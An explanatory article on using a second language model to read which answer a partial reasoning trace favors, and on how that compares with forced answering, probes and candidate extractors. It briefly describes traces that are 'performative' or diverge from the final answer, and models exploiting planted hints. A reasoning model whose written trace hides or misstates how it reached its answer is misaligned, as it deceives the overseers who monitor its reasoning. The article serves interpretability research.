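# Using a second language model to read which answer a partial reasoning trace favors

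## What does a reader model do, and how does it differ from asking the reasoning model itself?

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working at length before it gives an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Developers train such models, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that pass some check, most often that the final answer is correct. A trace cut off partway may already point toward an answer, and a second language model, called the reader, can read the partial trace and report which answer it points to.

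Language models generate text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a reasoning model as adding tokens to its trace until it produces a special end-of-thinking marker, then generating its answer from the question and the whole trace. That answer is the eventual answer, whether it is right or wrong. A prefix is the part of the trace from the beginning to a chosen cutoff point.

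*Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) notes that it is still disputed whether a trace faithfully records how the model reached its answer. A reader model has only the text of the trace, so its report is primarily about that text.

### The procedure

The basic experiment has five steps.

1. Put the question to the reasoning model once, and store the full trace together with the eventual answer.
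2. Split the trace into steps, such as sentences or paragraphs.
3. Cut the trace at several points. Each cut yields a prefix that contains everything up to that point.
4. Give each prefix separately to the reader, with an instruction to report which answer it favors, or to abstain (usually by writing "N/A") if it favors none yet.
5. Compare each report with the stored eventual answer.

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a reader model on traces from DeepSeek-R1 and the larger GPT-OSS model. The four-option questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. The researchers split the traces at blank lines. They gave the reader, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, the question, the options and a prefix of the trace, and it returned one letter or "N/A".

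Sullivan and Koller (2026) used a rather different version in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* to study whether reinforcement learning makes traces harder for outsiders to follow. They trained small models on grade-school arithmetic problems and cut each trace at every tenth of its length, with an empty prefix as a control. Three small chat models then guessed the number that the reasoning model would submit, without seeing the problem. Cutting at fixed fractions is simple and works on any trace, but the cut can fall in the middle of a calculation. One sample prefix in their prompts ends at "36 / 2 =". A cut at a paragraph break will more often leave a finished thought.

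Both studies cut prefixes from a completed trace, so all prefixes of a trace share the same final answer. Reasoning models usually choose tokens with some randomness, so a second run from the same prefix could reach a different answer. When a reader's report disagrees with the final answer, the reader may have misread the prefix, or it may have read the prefix correctly and the reasoning may have shifted to another answer later.

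### An invented trace

The following question and trace are invented. The question is "Which planet has the longest time from one sunrise to the next?" and the options are (A) Mercury, (B) Venus, (C) Mars and (D) Jupiter.

| Cut after step | Text that the step adds | Ideal report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "The options are Mercury, Venus, Mars and Jupiter. Let me take them in turn." | N/A |
| 2 | "Mars turns in about a day and Jupiter in about ten hours, so it can't be either of those." | N/A |
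| 3 | "On Mercury, sunrise to sunrise takes about 176 Earth days. That looks like the longest." | A |
| 4 | "Wait. Venus is a very slow rotator too. I should check it before I settle on Mercury." | N/A |
| 5 | "Venus needs about 243 Earth days to turn once, and 243 is more than 176." | B |
| 6 | "So the answer is Venus, option B." | B |

After step 2, the text has eliminated two options and given no reason to prefer either of the others, so a reader that picks one is guessing. By step 5, the comparison in the text leaves little doubt that the answer will be Venus, so a good reader should report B even though the text doesn't name Venus as the answer until step 6. The leaning of a prefix (the answer its text favors) can therefore be clear before the text states the answer.

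Step 4 is a judgment call. The table has "N/A" because the doubt raised in this step weakens the support for Mercury without supporting Venus, but a reader could reasonably stay with A. Real traces contain many passages like this one, and two careful people might label them differently.

The eventual answer here is B. The ideal reader matches it at two cuts, contradicts it at one and abstains at three. Its report of A after step 3 accurately reflects the text up to that point, but counts as a miss when the experimenter compares it with the eventual answer. On any trace that changes direction, a reader can therefore be accurate at every cut without always matching the eventual answer.

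Such changes occur in practice. *Reasoning Theater*, a plain-language summary from Goodfire, where most of the paper's authors work, describes a DeepSeek-R1 trace on a question about Python syntax. The model first leans toward option B, then moves to C after the trace mentions a difference between Python versions at step 38.

### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

The invented trace ends on a wrong answer. Sunrise to sunrise on Venus takes about 117 Earth days, well short of Mercury's 176. The 243 days in the trace is the time Venus takes to rotate once relative to the stars. This mistake helps separate four quantities that people loosely call "the model's answer". The table gives their values at the cut after step 3. For the second value, we have to assume that the model strongly associates Venus with long days and would answer B if stopped there.

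| Quantity | Value after step 3 | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer the text favors now (the leaning) | A | Read the prefix |
| The answer the model would give if stopped now | B (stipulated) | Stop the model and make it answer |
| The answer the model eventually gives | B | Let the trace run to its end |
| The correct answer | A | Consult the answer key |

A reader may be instructed to report the first quantity or to forecast the third, and studies usually score its report against the third. The two can differ even when the trace is complete. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2026), a model read whole traces without the question and extracted the option reached in each. In one case, the question was where tonsillar tissue is found, and the simulated user had replied "Are you sure?" to a correct answer. In its new trace, the model went over the options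 again and correctly concluded C, but it then answered D. An ideal reader of that trace would report C and be scored as wrong. The experiment put the model under repeated pushback, so the case shows that such a gap is possible but not how common it is in ordinary use.

Confusing the third and fourth quantities causes a different problem. Sullivan and Koller scored their readers on agreement with the submitted answer, whether or not it was right, and their results show why this was necessary. One of their models, a small version of Google's Gemma, solved only about 12 percent of the arithmetic problems after reinforcement learning. A reader that correctly named this model's submitted answer every time would score about 12 percent against the answer key.

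### Asking the reasoning model itself

Measuring the second quantity, the answer if stopped now, requires intervening on the reasoning model. The usual method is forced answering, which means cutting the trace and making the same model answer at once. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) made early use of it on chains of thought in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, calling it "early answering". They prompted a 175-billion-parameter assistant model to think step by step on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, cut each chain after every sentence, and asked for an answer each time. Then they checked how often that answer matched the one the model gave after the complete chain. The chain changed the answer less than 10 percent of the time on three sets of school-level science questions and more than 60 percent of the time on a set of algebra problems. The chains averaged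 four sentences, which is short by present standards. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, applied the same truncation test to traces that break a question into subquestions.

With current reasoning models, the experimenter inserts the end-of-thinking marker early and then supplies the opening words of an answer. Boppana and colleagues ended these opening words where the option letter belongs, so that the model's next token had to be its choice, and recorded the probability of each letter. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, forced an answer after every sentence of a trace, producing a sequence A₀, A₁, …, Aₙ, where A₀ is the answer with no reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the answer changed at least once in 32 percent of queries.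 Some changes were brief, with the forced answer returning to the earlier option within a few sentences.

In the notation of *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, q is the question, r is the full trace and r≤b is its first b tokens. The reasoning model draws its eventual answer a from the distribution p(a | q, r) and its forced answer from p(a | q, r≤b). Only the amount of trace differs, but that may be enough to change the answer. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a forecasting model that had to answer with an empty trace gave its usual answer on only 67 percent of test questions. A reader's report comes from the probabilities of a different model, which is given r≤b, an instruction and perhaps q.

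Forced answering lets the reasoning model use everything it has computed over the prefix, including what it didn't write down, plus a few more steps of computation before it answers. But the interruption may itself affect the result, so the forced answer needn't be the one the model was about to give. With smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, Boppana and colleagues found that forced answers did poorly, and in two of the models they became less accurate in the second half of the trace. The researchers suspect that an abrupt stop leaves a small model continuing from text unlike what it would normally generate.

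A probe avoids the interruption. It is a small classifier that researchers train to predict the eventual answer from the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token. Boppana and colleagues trained one probe for each layer on prefixes of random length, so that it would work at any point in a trace. Each probe weighs and pools the activations of all the tokens so far. On DeepSeek-R1's answers to MMLU-Redux questions, the best one predicted the eventual answer 88 percent of the time, averaged over all positions in the trace. A simpler probe that used a single token's activations was right 32 percent of the time, where guessing among four options would give about 25. To check that the pooling probe was not solving the questions by itself, the researchers also trained one on random labels, and its accuracy was only 28 percent. Because a probe learns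 to predict the eventual answer, its output is closer to a forecast of the third quantity than to a measurement of the second.

### Why use a reader

A reader model has less information than these methods use. It sees the text of the prefix, sometimes with the question, but none of the reasoning model's computation. This makes it harder to find out what the reasoning model would answer, because that model may settle on an option well before its text gives any sign of it. But the restriction is needed to test what an outsider could learn from the text.

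A reader model is also easy to apply because it works from text alone. Probes require the reasoning model's weights, or at least its activations, along with a set of finished traces to train on. Forced answering can be done without the weights, but only by running the model again from an edited trace. A reader can read traces from a model that its developer has since withdrawn, or compare traces from several companies' models using the same instruction. It does need the trace itself, so it can't be used when a provider withholds the trace or releases only a summary.

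A receiver model resembles a reader, but it answers the question itself instead of reporting which answer the trace favors. *Reasoning that Travels* (2026) cut stored traces into ten cumulative prefixes and passed them to receivers, which answered either immediately or after continuing the reasoning. Given the invented trace up to step 3, a receiver may answer Mercury from its own knowledge of astronomy. At step 6, it may correct the trace's mistake and answer Mercury again, whereas an accurate reader would report Venus.

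## What should the reader be told to report?

The same chat model can serve as a reader or a receiver, depending on its instructions, so their wording affects what is measured. Boppana and colleagues' prompt for Gemini-2.5-Flash shows most of the choices involved.

### The *Reasoning Theater* prompt

Gemini had to infer which answer the reasoning model was "most likely" to choose if it finished reasoning. The task came with six rules. Rule 6 only limits the output to A, B, C, D or "N/A". Each of the other five prevents a particular error but has some drawback.

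Rule 1 forbids the reader to solve the question. Without it, a capable reader could ignore the trace, work out the answer and still look accurate, because good reasoning models are usually right. *THINK-Bench* (Li, Chang and Wu, 2025) tested eleven reasoning models on 1,375 questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and DeepSeek-R1 answered about 89 percent of them correctly. A reader that could solve all of those questions would match DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer about 89 percent of the time without reading its traces. However, reading a trace sometimes requires a little solving. Given Sullivan and Koller's prefix that ends at "36 / 2 =", a reader that refused to do any arithmetic couldn't report that 18 comes next. A one-letter report also doesn't show whether the reader followed the rule.

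Under rule 2, the reader may use only evidence from the reasoning text, so it may neither solve the question itself nor rely on a hunch. Without this rule, a reader that associates Venus with long days might report Venus after step 2 of the invented trace, when only Mercury and Venus remain. But the rule conflicts with forecasting the model's answer, which benefits from background knowledge about the question and the model's habits. A reader that ignores this knowledge will describe the text more faithfully but probably predict the eventual answer less well.

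Rule 3 treats the mere mention or description of an option as neutral. Reasoning models often go through all the options early on, and a careless reader may mistake the first one named, or the one discussed at greatest length, for the favorite. The rule also discards some real evidence. A trace that keeps returning to one option may well be about to choose it, but the repetition doesn't count unless the text also includes a judgment.

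Rule 4 defines what does count, which the prompt calls "directional cues". Positive cues include "therefore" and "it must be", and negative ones include "not correct" and "so we can rule this out". Under this rule, factual statements without a judgment imply no direction. This should make reports more consistent from one prefix to the next, but it also encourages the reader to look for phrases. Step 5 of the invented trace plainly leans toward Venus, but it only compares two numbers, so a reader that applies rule 4 strictly could return "N/A". Elimination raises a similar problem. If a trace rejects three of four options, only the fourth is left, but it has no positive cue of its own, and the prompt doesn't specify whether the reader should complete the inference. When researchers compare models, a terse model may also appear to settle on its answers later than a wordy one just because it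 writes "therefore" less often.

Rule 5 requires the reader to return "N/A" if it sees no clear signal, and to prefer caution to an early guess. This prevents arbitrary letters at the start of a trace, but it also delays the reader's reports. *Reasoning Theater* compares the reader's accuracy with that of probes and forced answers, and treats the gap as a measure of "performative" reasoning, meaning text that still reads like open deliberation after the model has internally settled on an answer. Some of that gap may come from the instruction to be cautious. The instruction is less likely to explain why the gap was larger on MMLU-Redux than on GPQA-Diamond, since it was the same for both.

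### Forecast, commitment or leaning

The prompt instructs the reader to forecast the eventual answer. The paper's methods section describes the reader as predicting whether the model "has committed to a final answer". On the project's web page, Boppana and colleagues write that the reader infers which answer the model is "leaning towards". These are different questions, and a reader could reasonably give a different set of reports for each one on the invented trace.

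| Cut after step | Forecast | Commitment | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lists the options) | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| 2 (rules out Mars and Jupiter) | N/A | N/A | N/A |
| 3 (Mercury "looks like the longest") | A | N/A | A |
| 4 (decides to check Venus) | A | N/A | N/A |
| 5 (243 is more than 176) | B | N/A | B |
| 6 (states Venus, option B) | B | B | B |

At step 3, the text favors Mercury, but "looks like" is too tentative to count as a commitment. At step 5, the comparison favors Venus, but the trace doesn't yet contain that conclusion.

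At step 4, the forecast and the leaning can differ. A forecaster might still predict Mercury despite the new doubt, because reasoning models do a lot of checking after they have found an answer. In the tests by Li, Chang and Wu, about half of DeepSeek-R1's tokens came after the correct answer first appeared. Much of this checking presumably doesn't change the answer.

The wording of a self-check is a poor guide to whether it will affect the final answer. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted small reasoning models 50 times from each step of their traces and counted how often they reached the original final answer. In one geometry trace, two self-checking steps began with "Alternatively, maybe" and raised the possibility of a mistake. One left the chance of reaching the original answer unchanged, while the other, which led the model to find a sign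 error, increased it from about 52 to about 94 percent.

The three columns agree with the eventual answer, B, to different degrees. The forecast matches it twice, contradicts it twice and abstains twice. The leaning matches it twice, contradicts it once and abstains three times. The commitment report matches it once, never contradicts it and abstains five times. None of these imaginary readers has misread the trace. The percentage each reader scores depends on how the experimenter counts abstentions. Even before that choice, a claim that a reader detects the answer at some point in a trace means little without the question the reader was answering.

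It is unclear which of the three Gemini reported. Its task was to forecast, but rules 2 to 4 limit it to what the text favors, and rule 5 mentions both a "directional signal" and "commitment". Its output is probably best described as a cautious report of the leaning. A caption in the paper gives another version, in which the reader determines whether the trace "contains a potential final answer". That would be true of Mercury at step 3 and still true at step 4, since doubting an answer doesn't remove it from the text.

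### Other questions to ask about a trace

Researchers with different aims have asked a second model other questions, and some of their results look like evidence of which answer a partial trace favors but are not.

**Is the thought sufficient?** *FlashThink* (Jiang, Quan and colleagues, 2025) stops reasoning models early to save tokens. It divides a trace into chunks as the model writes it. After each chunk, a verification model receives the question and the text so far, and answers yes or no to whether the thought is sufficient to support solving the question. At the first "yes", the reasoning model stops thinking and writes its answer.

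A "yes" doesn't name an answer, and it can come before the text favors one. One example in *FlashThink* asks for x in 2⁸ = 4ˣ. The verification model stopped the trace after the reasoning model had noted that 4 is 2 squared and that a common base might make comparison easier. The trace did not yet contain a value for x, and the reasoning model worked out x = 4 while writing its answer. Stopping there reduced the output from 1,850 tokens to 137. In a four-option physics problem about two astronauts moving at large fractions of the speed of light, the verification model stopped the trace even earlier, when the reasoning model had only noted that it couldn't add their velocities in the ordinary way. No reader could have named the favored option at that point. The reasoning model did all the calculations in its answer and then chose C.

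The yes-or-no question is useful for deciding whether further thinking is worthwhile, which depends on the difficulty of the question as well as on the text. Jiang and colleagues trained verification models for this task. To make the training labels, they stopped the reasoning model after each chunk and made it answer. They labeled a prefix sufficient if the answer was right or scored the same as the answer from the full trace. A model trained on such labels learns to predict the results of forced answering.

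**Which candidate answers does the trace state?** A candidate extractor marks every line that states a possible answer, which produces a history of the answers considered. In the invented trace, if the extractor ignores the opening list of options, the history has two entries, Mercury at step 3 and Venus at step 6. An experimenter could take the most recent entry as the leaning. This would be right at steps 3 and 6, but it would miss the doubt about Mercury at step 4 and would still give Mercury at step 5, although the text has turned to Venus by then. The history is better for finding explicit changes of answer than for finding when the evidence shifts.

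**Where does the correct answer first appear?** To measure how much of a trace is superfluous, Li, Chang and Wu gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the problem, the correct answer and the whole solution, split into paragraphs numbered from 0. The prompt told it to review the solution paragraph by paragraph and return the number of the paragraph where the earliest correct answer occurs, or −1 if there is none. From this they calculated

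Efficiency = (1/N) Σ T̂ᵢ/Tᵢ,

where N is the number of questions, Tᵢ is the number of tokens in trace i and T̂ᵢ is the number up to the first correct answer. They set T̂ᵢ to zero if the model never produced the correct answer. One example asks for the price of a pencil in cents. DeepSeek-R1 reached 29 cents after 278 of 819 tokens, an efficiency of about 34 percent.

This locates answer leakage, the point where the correct final answer first appears explicitly in the trace. It can't detect when a trace leans toward a wrong answer. The correct answer to the invented question is Mercury, so the judge should return 2, the index of step 3. It could also return 0, because Mercury appears in the opening list of options and the prompt has no rule about lists like Boppana and colleagues'. Neither number would show that the trace ended on Venus. The remaining tokens would also be misleading, because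 the efficiency measure treats everything after the first correct answer as surplus, and here that text changed the outcome.

Giving the judge the correct answer also introduces hindsight. In the pencil example, the DeepSeek-R1 trace calculates 0.29 and labels it as dollars just before it gives 29 cents. A judge looking for 29 has to decide whether 0.29 already counts, and it might not have identified 0.29 as an answer at all without being given the correct one.

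A stricter prompt in *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) addresses some of these problems. The traces were on mathematics problems, and the model often ran out of tokens before finishing. The prompt told Gemini-2.5-Flash to judge whether a trace stated the reference answer as its own result, as in "therefore the angle is X". It also told the judge not to solve the problem or infer an answer from incomplete reasoning, and to ignore intermediate values, rejected candidates, copied numbers and coincidental matches. By this standard, Mercury isn't the answer of the full invented trace, because the trace later rejects it. But the ban on inference also excludes an answer that the trace favors without stating it, so a judge given the first five steps and asked about Venus should say no.

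Either prompt would be more relevant to what the model goes on to do if it used the model's final answer instead of the correct one. The reader would then find the first place where the trace states that final answer, which is step 6 in the invented trace if we ignore the list of options. This is often later than the point where the text begins to favor the answer. It also requires knowing how the trace ends, so it can only be done once the trace is complete.

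### Should the reader be allowed to abstain?

The case for letting the reader abstain is strongest at the beginning of a trace. After step 1 of the invented trace, the text favors no answer, so any letter would be a guess or come from the reader's own knowledge of astronomy. Boppana and colleagues say they offer "N/A" to remove an incentive for the reader to compute the answer from its own knowledge. If the reader had to choose a letter, it would be right about a quarter of the time by chance on four-option questions, and more often if it knew the subject.

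However, "N/A" puts very different situations under one label. It covers step 1, where the reasoning has barely begun, step 2, where two options remain, and step 4, where the trace has started to raise doubts about an answer it had nearly settled on. It also hides any leaning that the reader judges too weak to report. Nobody has defined how much evidence a "clear directional signal" requires, so each reader sets its own threshold, and two readers that interpret a text the same way may still abstain at different points.

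Li and colleagues' study of repeated pushback provides some evidence that readers disagree mostly about whether to abstain. Their reader, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, could return "N" instead of an option letter if the trace reached no clear conclusion. To check its labels, they gave some of the same traces to GPT-4o. In the cases where the first reader had found a correct conclusion but the model being studied had then given a wrong answer, GPT-4o named the same letter 86 percent of the time, abstained 13 percent of the time and named a different letter 1 percent of the time. These traces were complete, and the first reader had by definition named a letter in every case. I expect the threshold for abstaining to matter more with prefixes, where the evidence is thinner and either reader may abstain.

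The experimenter can ask the reader for its best guess and for a separate yes or no on whether the text supports that guess. The experimenter can then count the unsupported guesses or leave them out. Giving the reader an empty prefix, as Sullivan and Koller did as a control, shows how many of the guesses would have been right with no trace.

### Labels, probabilities, explanations and quotations

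A single letter is easy to score, but it doesn't show how strongly the trace favors each option. Probes and forced answers both give a probability for every option, so a reader that returns one letter gives less information than the methods it is compared with. A reader that could split its probability between options could give Mercury and Venus about 50 percent each at step 2, and would need "N/A" less often.

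A forecast is easier to check than a leaning. The experimenter can restart the reasoning model many times from the same prefix, as Du and colleagues did, and count how often it reaches each answer, but no experiment reveals that a passage favors Mercury by exactly 70 percent. Even so, readers may not be able to give precise forecasts. Du and colleagues asked language models to rate, from −1 to 1, how much each step changed the chance of reaching the final answer. When the ratings were scored on how well they identified the few steps that mattered, the best model without special training got about a ninth of the highest score that noise in the data allowed. This task is harder than naming the favored answer, but the result suggests caution about small changes in a reader's probabilities.

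Asking for an explanation before the label may help a reader with a long prefix, where an early "so it must be A" can be out of date by the end. The explanation also gives people something to check. However, the reader could use the explanation to solve the question itself, which rule 1 is meant to prevent. Boppana and colleagues asked for only the letter in their prediction prompt. In a separate prompt for finding where a trace changes course, they asked the same model for a brief analysis and a description of each change. Even when asked for only a letter, a reader that is itself a reasoning model may work through the question before answering.

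A quotation is a simpler form of evidence. The reader copies the sentence that best supports its report, and a simple program checks that the sentence occurs in the prefix. After step 3, the quotation would be "That looks like the longest." This makes it harder to report an answer that nothing in the text supports, though a reader could still solve the question first and then look for a suitable sentence. If a trace has eliminated three options in three separate paragraphs, no single sentence is enough to support the conclusion, so the reader should be free to quote several.

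### Does the wording change the result?

No published experiment appears to have given the same prefixes to the same reader under different instructions and compared the answers it reported. Boppana and colleagues chose the wording of their forced-answering prompts by how often it made the model immediately answer with a letter, but they describe no similar comparison for the reader's prompt. Du and colleagues compared two ways of asking about a step. One asked directly for the change the step made, and the other asked for the chance of reaching the answer, from which they derived the change. However, their judges saw the complete response, so this did not test reading prefixes.

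The closest evidence comes from Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*. They wanted to detect traces in which a model had taken a shortcut, such as relying on a hint that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. They expected such a model to be confident too early. They cut each trace at successive steps and asked the model that had written it whether its answer would pass a check. They measured its confidence in one version as the probability that it would reply "pass" rather than "not pass", and in another as a number the model stated.

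They scored each version by how well it separated shortcut traces from honest ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. On mathematics problems with the professor's hint, the pass-or-fail version scored 0.283, so it tended to rank the traces the wrong way round, while the stated-number version scored 0.763. On programming problems with the solution placed at the start of the prompt, the scores were 0.261 and 0.588, respectively. In three of the six settings, though, the two versions scored within about 0.03 of each other.

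Zhang and colleagues asked a model about the correctness of its own answer, so the size of these differences may not carry over to a separate reader that reports a leaning. But the differences do show that changing the form of the question can reverse a result on identical text. Checking for this in a reader study would take little extra compute, because the traces and eventual answers are already stored and only the reader has to run again.

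## How does a reader handle answers that are not multiple choice?

On a multiple-choice question, the reader picks from a short list of options, and a program can score its choice by comparing two letters. Many questions have no such list, so the reader has to find the favored number, algebraic expression or phrase in the text of the trace.

Open-ended answers are harder to read because intermediate results look like answers. A trace on a geometry problem may contain dozens of lines that end in a number, but only a few of them give the requested quantity. The same answer can also take several forms, such as 0.5 and 1/2, which makes it harder to tell whether the reader's report matches the eventual answer. And because an open-ended question has so many possible answers, a trace can seldom favor one by ruling out the others, as the invented trace about the planets did with Mars and Jupiter.

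One advantage of open answers is that a match is unlikely to be luck, because a blind guess at a three-digit number almost never succeeds. The reader may still have solved the problem on its own, however.

Without a list of options, the alternatives to a reader are also limited. Boppana and colleagues' probes gave a probability for each option letter, which doesn't work when the options aren't known in advance. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, worked mostly with mathematics problems. They trained their probes to predict whether the answer a model had just reached was correct, rather than which answer it was.

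Sullivan and Koller gave their readers an easy version of the task, since the answer to a grade-school arithmetic problem is a single number. Harder math problems require explicit rules about what counts as an answer.

### The candidate extractor

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, wrote such rules for a candidate extractor. They wanted to know what reasoning models do after they first reach an answer. The extractor receives the problem and the trace with numbered lines. For a trace C made up of lines s₁, s₂, …, s_N, it returns

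Extract(C) = {(i, aᵢ) : line sᵢ contains a candidate answer},

where i is the line number and aᵢ is the answer found there.

The prompt first requires the extractor to identify which quantity the problem asks for and in what form, such as an integer, a fraction in lowest terms or a remainder after division by 1,000. Every answer it records must have this form.

The extractor then goes through the trace line by line. A line counts if it states the target or determines it after a short mechanical step. The prompt lists the permitted steps, which include simple arithmetic on explicit numbers, reducing a fraction, taking a remainder or the last few digits, rounding as the problem asks, and simplifying a square root. The extractor performs the step itself and records the result. In one of the prompt's examples, the problem asks for m + n where the answer has the form m√n. If a line contains 12√18,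 the extractor simplifies it to 36√2 and records 36 + 2 = 38.

A line doesn't count if reaching the target from it would take a new equation, a division into cases or several steps of geometry. Bounds and general identities don't count either, unless the problem asks for them. When a trace repeats an answer, the extractor records it again with the new line number.

The extractor must not judge whether a candidate is correct or work through the solution again. Kang and colleagues argue that it only has to understand what the question asks for, not be able to solve it. A second version of their prompt adds that the candidates may differ from the model's final answer, and that the extractor shouldn't use that answer to find them.

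### Finding the current answer at a cut

To get a current answer for any prefix, the experimenter takes the last candidate recorded before the cut, or "N/A" if there is none.

The following problem and trace are invented. "You roll two fair dice. The probability that they add up to at least 10 is m/n in lowest terms. What is m + n?"

| Line | Text | Extractor's record | Last candidate at this cut |
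|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Two dice give 36 equally likely outcomes." | None | N/A |
| 2 | "Sums of 10, 11 and 12 come up in 3, 2 and 1 ways, which makes 6." | None | N/A |
| 3 | "So the probability is 6/36." | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | "Then m + n = 6 + 36 = 42." | 42 | 42 |
| 5 | "Wait, m/n has to be in lowest terms." | None | 42 |
| 6 | "6/36 is 1/6, so m + n = 7." | 7 | 7 |

The 6 in line 2 is an intermediate result, so the extractor should skip it. Line 3 counts because 6/36 reduces to 1/6, and 1 + 6 is 7. But the model then adds 6 and 36 without reducing the fraction and writes 42. The extractor's record of 7 at line 3 is mathematically correct but doesn't match what the model is about to write, because the rule on mechanical steps works only if the reasoning model carries them out correctly.

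The last candidate can fail to reflect what the text already supports, as in the trace about the planets. After line 2, a reader that has the question could report 7, since the text now contains both the 6 and the 36. After line 5, a careful reader would report 7 or abstain, while the last candidate is still 42.

The last-candidate method also yields no answer until the trace states its first candidate. In Kang and colleagues' data, 16.8 to 47.8 percent of the tokens came after that point, depending on the model, so more than half came before it. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote about 10,700 tokens before its first candidate and 3,700 after it. A reader can add the most in that first stretch, where the text may favor an answer that no line yet determines.

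### Reading with hindsight

The extractor reads the finished trace, so it is an imperfect guide to what a reader could learn from a prefix. When it checks whether line 40 presents an answer, its input also includes lines 41 to 400.

Suppose a problem is to count the possible seating arrangements, and a trace contains the line "That gives 48 arrangements." The next line is "But this only covers the cases where Ann sits on the left, so I have to double it." A reader given the trace up to the first line would reasonably report 48. An extractor given the whole trace might leave out 48 because it is only a partial count. The current answer after the first line would then be "N/A", even though the text up to that point seemed to have an answer.

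In their main prompt, Kang and colleagues instruct the extractor to treat each line independently, which should reduce this effect, but the later lines are still in the input. Running the extractor separately on each prefix would show how many of its records depend on later lines. They didn't report such a test, though a small detector they trained on the extractor's labels takes only the question and one sentence at a time as input.

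*On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) uses a definition that suits prefixes better. A sentence is an "answer proposal" if it contains an answer value and someone who has read only that far would find it plausible that the model will stop within the next couple of sentences. By this definition, 48 is a proposal however the trace continues.

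Other methods deliberately give the reader hindsight. *APR* (2026) gives a language model the whole trace and the final answer, and instructs it to copy the first sentence in which the reasoning model reaches that answer.

### How reliable are the extractor's records?

Kang and colleagues applied the extractor to eight reasoning models, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters. Each model produced 3,427 traces on problems from five mathematics benchmarks: the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME, the AMC (another school competition), Olympiad Bench and Math500. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the researchers ran each one 32 times, and AIME traces make up more than half of the total.

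Four people checked 426 candidates from 100 randomly chosen traces. They judged that 94.1 percent of the marked sentences contained a candidate answer and that 94.0 percent of the extracted answers had a suitable form. The first candidate tended to appear at similar points in the traces when Kang and colleagues changed the extractor's model or prompt.

The human check could catch lines that the extractor had marked wrongly but not lines it had missed, because the annotators saw only the marked lines. To keep misses rare, the prompt lists many cues, such as "thus" and "we get", and instructs the extractor to include doubtful lines if one trivial step leads to the target. But nobody measured how often the extractor misses lines. If it misses the line where a trace changes its answer, the last-candidate method keeps returning the old answer.

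The annotators also saw each sentence with the problem and a reference solution, but apparently without the surrounding trace. That is enough to judge "So the answer is 5?", which their instructions gave as an example of a valid candidate. But with "That gives 48 arrangements", they may need the preceding lines to tell what the number refers to.

Cheng and colleagues are stricter about what counts as an answer, excluding hedged guesses such as "Maybe the answer is X" and sentences that only question an answer. Their language-model judge had an average precision of 0.89 against their own labels. Counting tentative answers will tend to make the first candidate appear earlier and increase the number of changes of answer.

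### How often do later candidates differ?

Kang and colleagues call the text between two successive candidates a reflection. They used a rule-based checker to mark each candidate as correct or incorrect, and compared the candidates on either side of each reflection. More than 90 percent of reflections left the answer unchanged: both candidates were correct, or both gave the same wrong answer. In most cases, fewer than 2 percent replaced a wrong answer with the correct one. Averaged over the five benchmarks, the models' final answers were right only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points more often than their first candidates.

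These are percentages of reflections. The percentage of traces that change their answer can be larger, because a trace that states the same answer nine times adds eight unchanged reflections, while one that switches once and stops adds only one changed reflection. Cheng and colleagues counted traces instead, using three 32-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems and multiple-choice questions, and found that between 11 and 16 percent of traces proposed more than one distinct answer.

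Both results suggest that the latest candidate is usually the eventual answer. A reader can therefore score well on late prefixes by copying the last answer it finds. A proper test uses prefixes that end before the first candidate appears and prefixes from the minority of traces that switch answers.

While preparing training data, Kang and colleagues also found that an answer forced immediately after a candidate differed from that candidate in fewer than 0.5 percent of cases. However, they had kept only traces that ended with the correct answer and stated it more than six times. These traces probably came from problems that were easy for the model, and agreement could be lower on traces that switch between answers.

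### Simpler ways to locate an answer

A program can search for the answer without a language model. In an appendix, *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets the model finish, splits its trace at blank lines or at words such as "Wait" and "But", and finds the earliest chunk that contains the final answer. This takes little compute and gives the same result every time, but like the method in *APR*, it needs the finished trace and searches for only one answer.

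Short answers cause false matches. Dang and colleagues reproduce a DeepSeek-R1 trace that counts the Rs in "strawberry". The final answer is 3, but the first digit 3 in the trace labels the third letter in a numbered list, when only one R has been counted. A line-by-line search would stop there. Searching larger chunks makes this error less serious, because the same list continues to the third R, but it also locates the answer less precisely. The trace also often writes "three", which a search for the digit would miss.

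A reasoning trace for a multiple-choice question may describe the right option without giving its letter. In that case, Dang and colleagues take words that signal a summary or a reflection to mean that the model has reached a decision. They don't report checking how often this search finds the right place in the trace.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, to read the answers. They grouped the paragraphs of each trace into chunks, starting a new one wherever a paragraph contained a phrase such as "wait", "double-check" or "another way". Gemini then extracted the result, if any, that each chunk reached at its end and judged whether it equaled the correct answer. The researchers merged chunks without a result into a neighboring chunk that had one.

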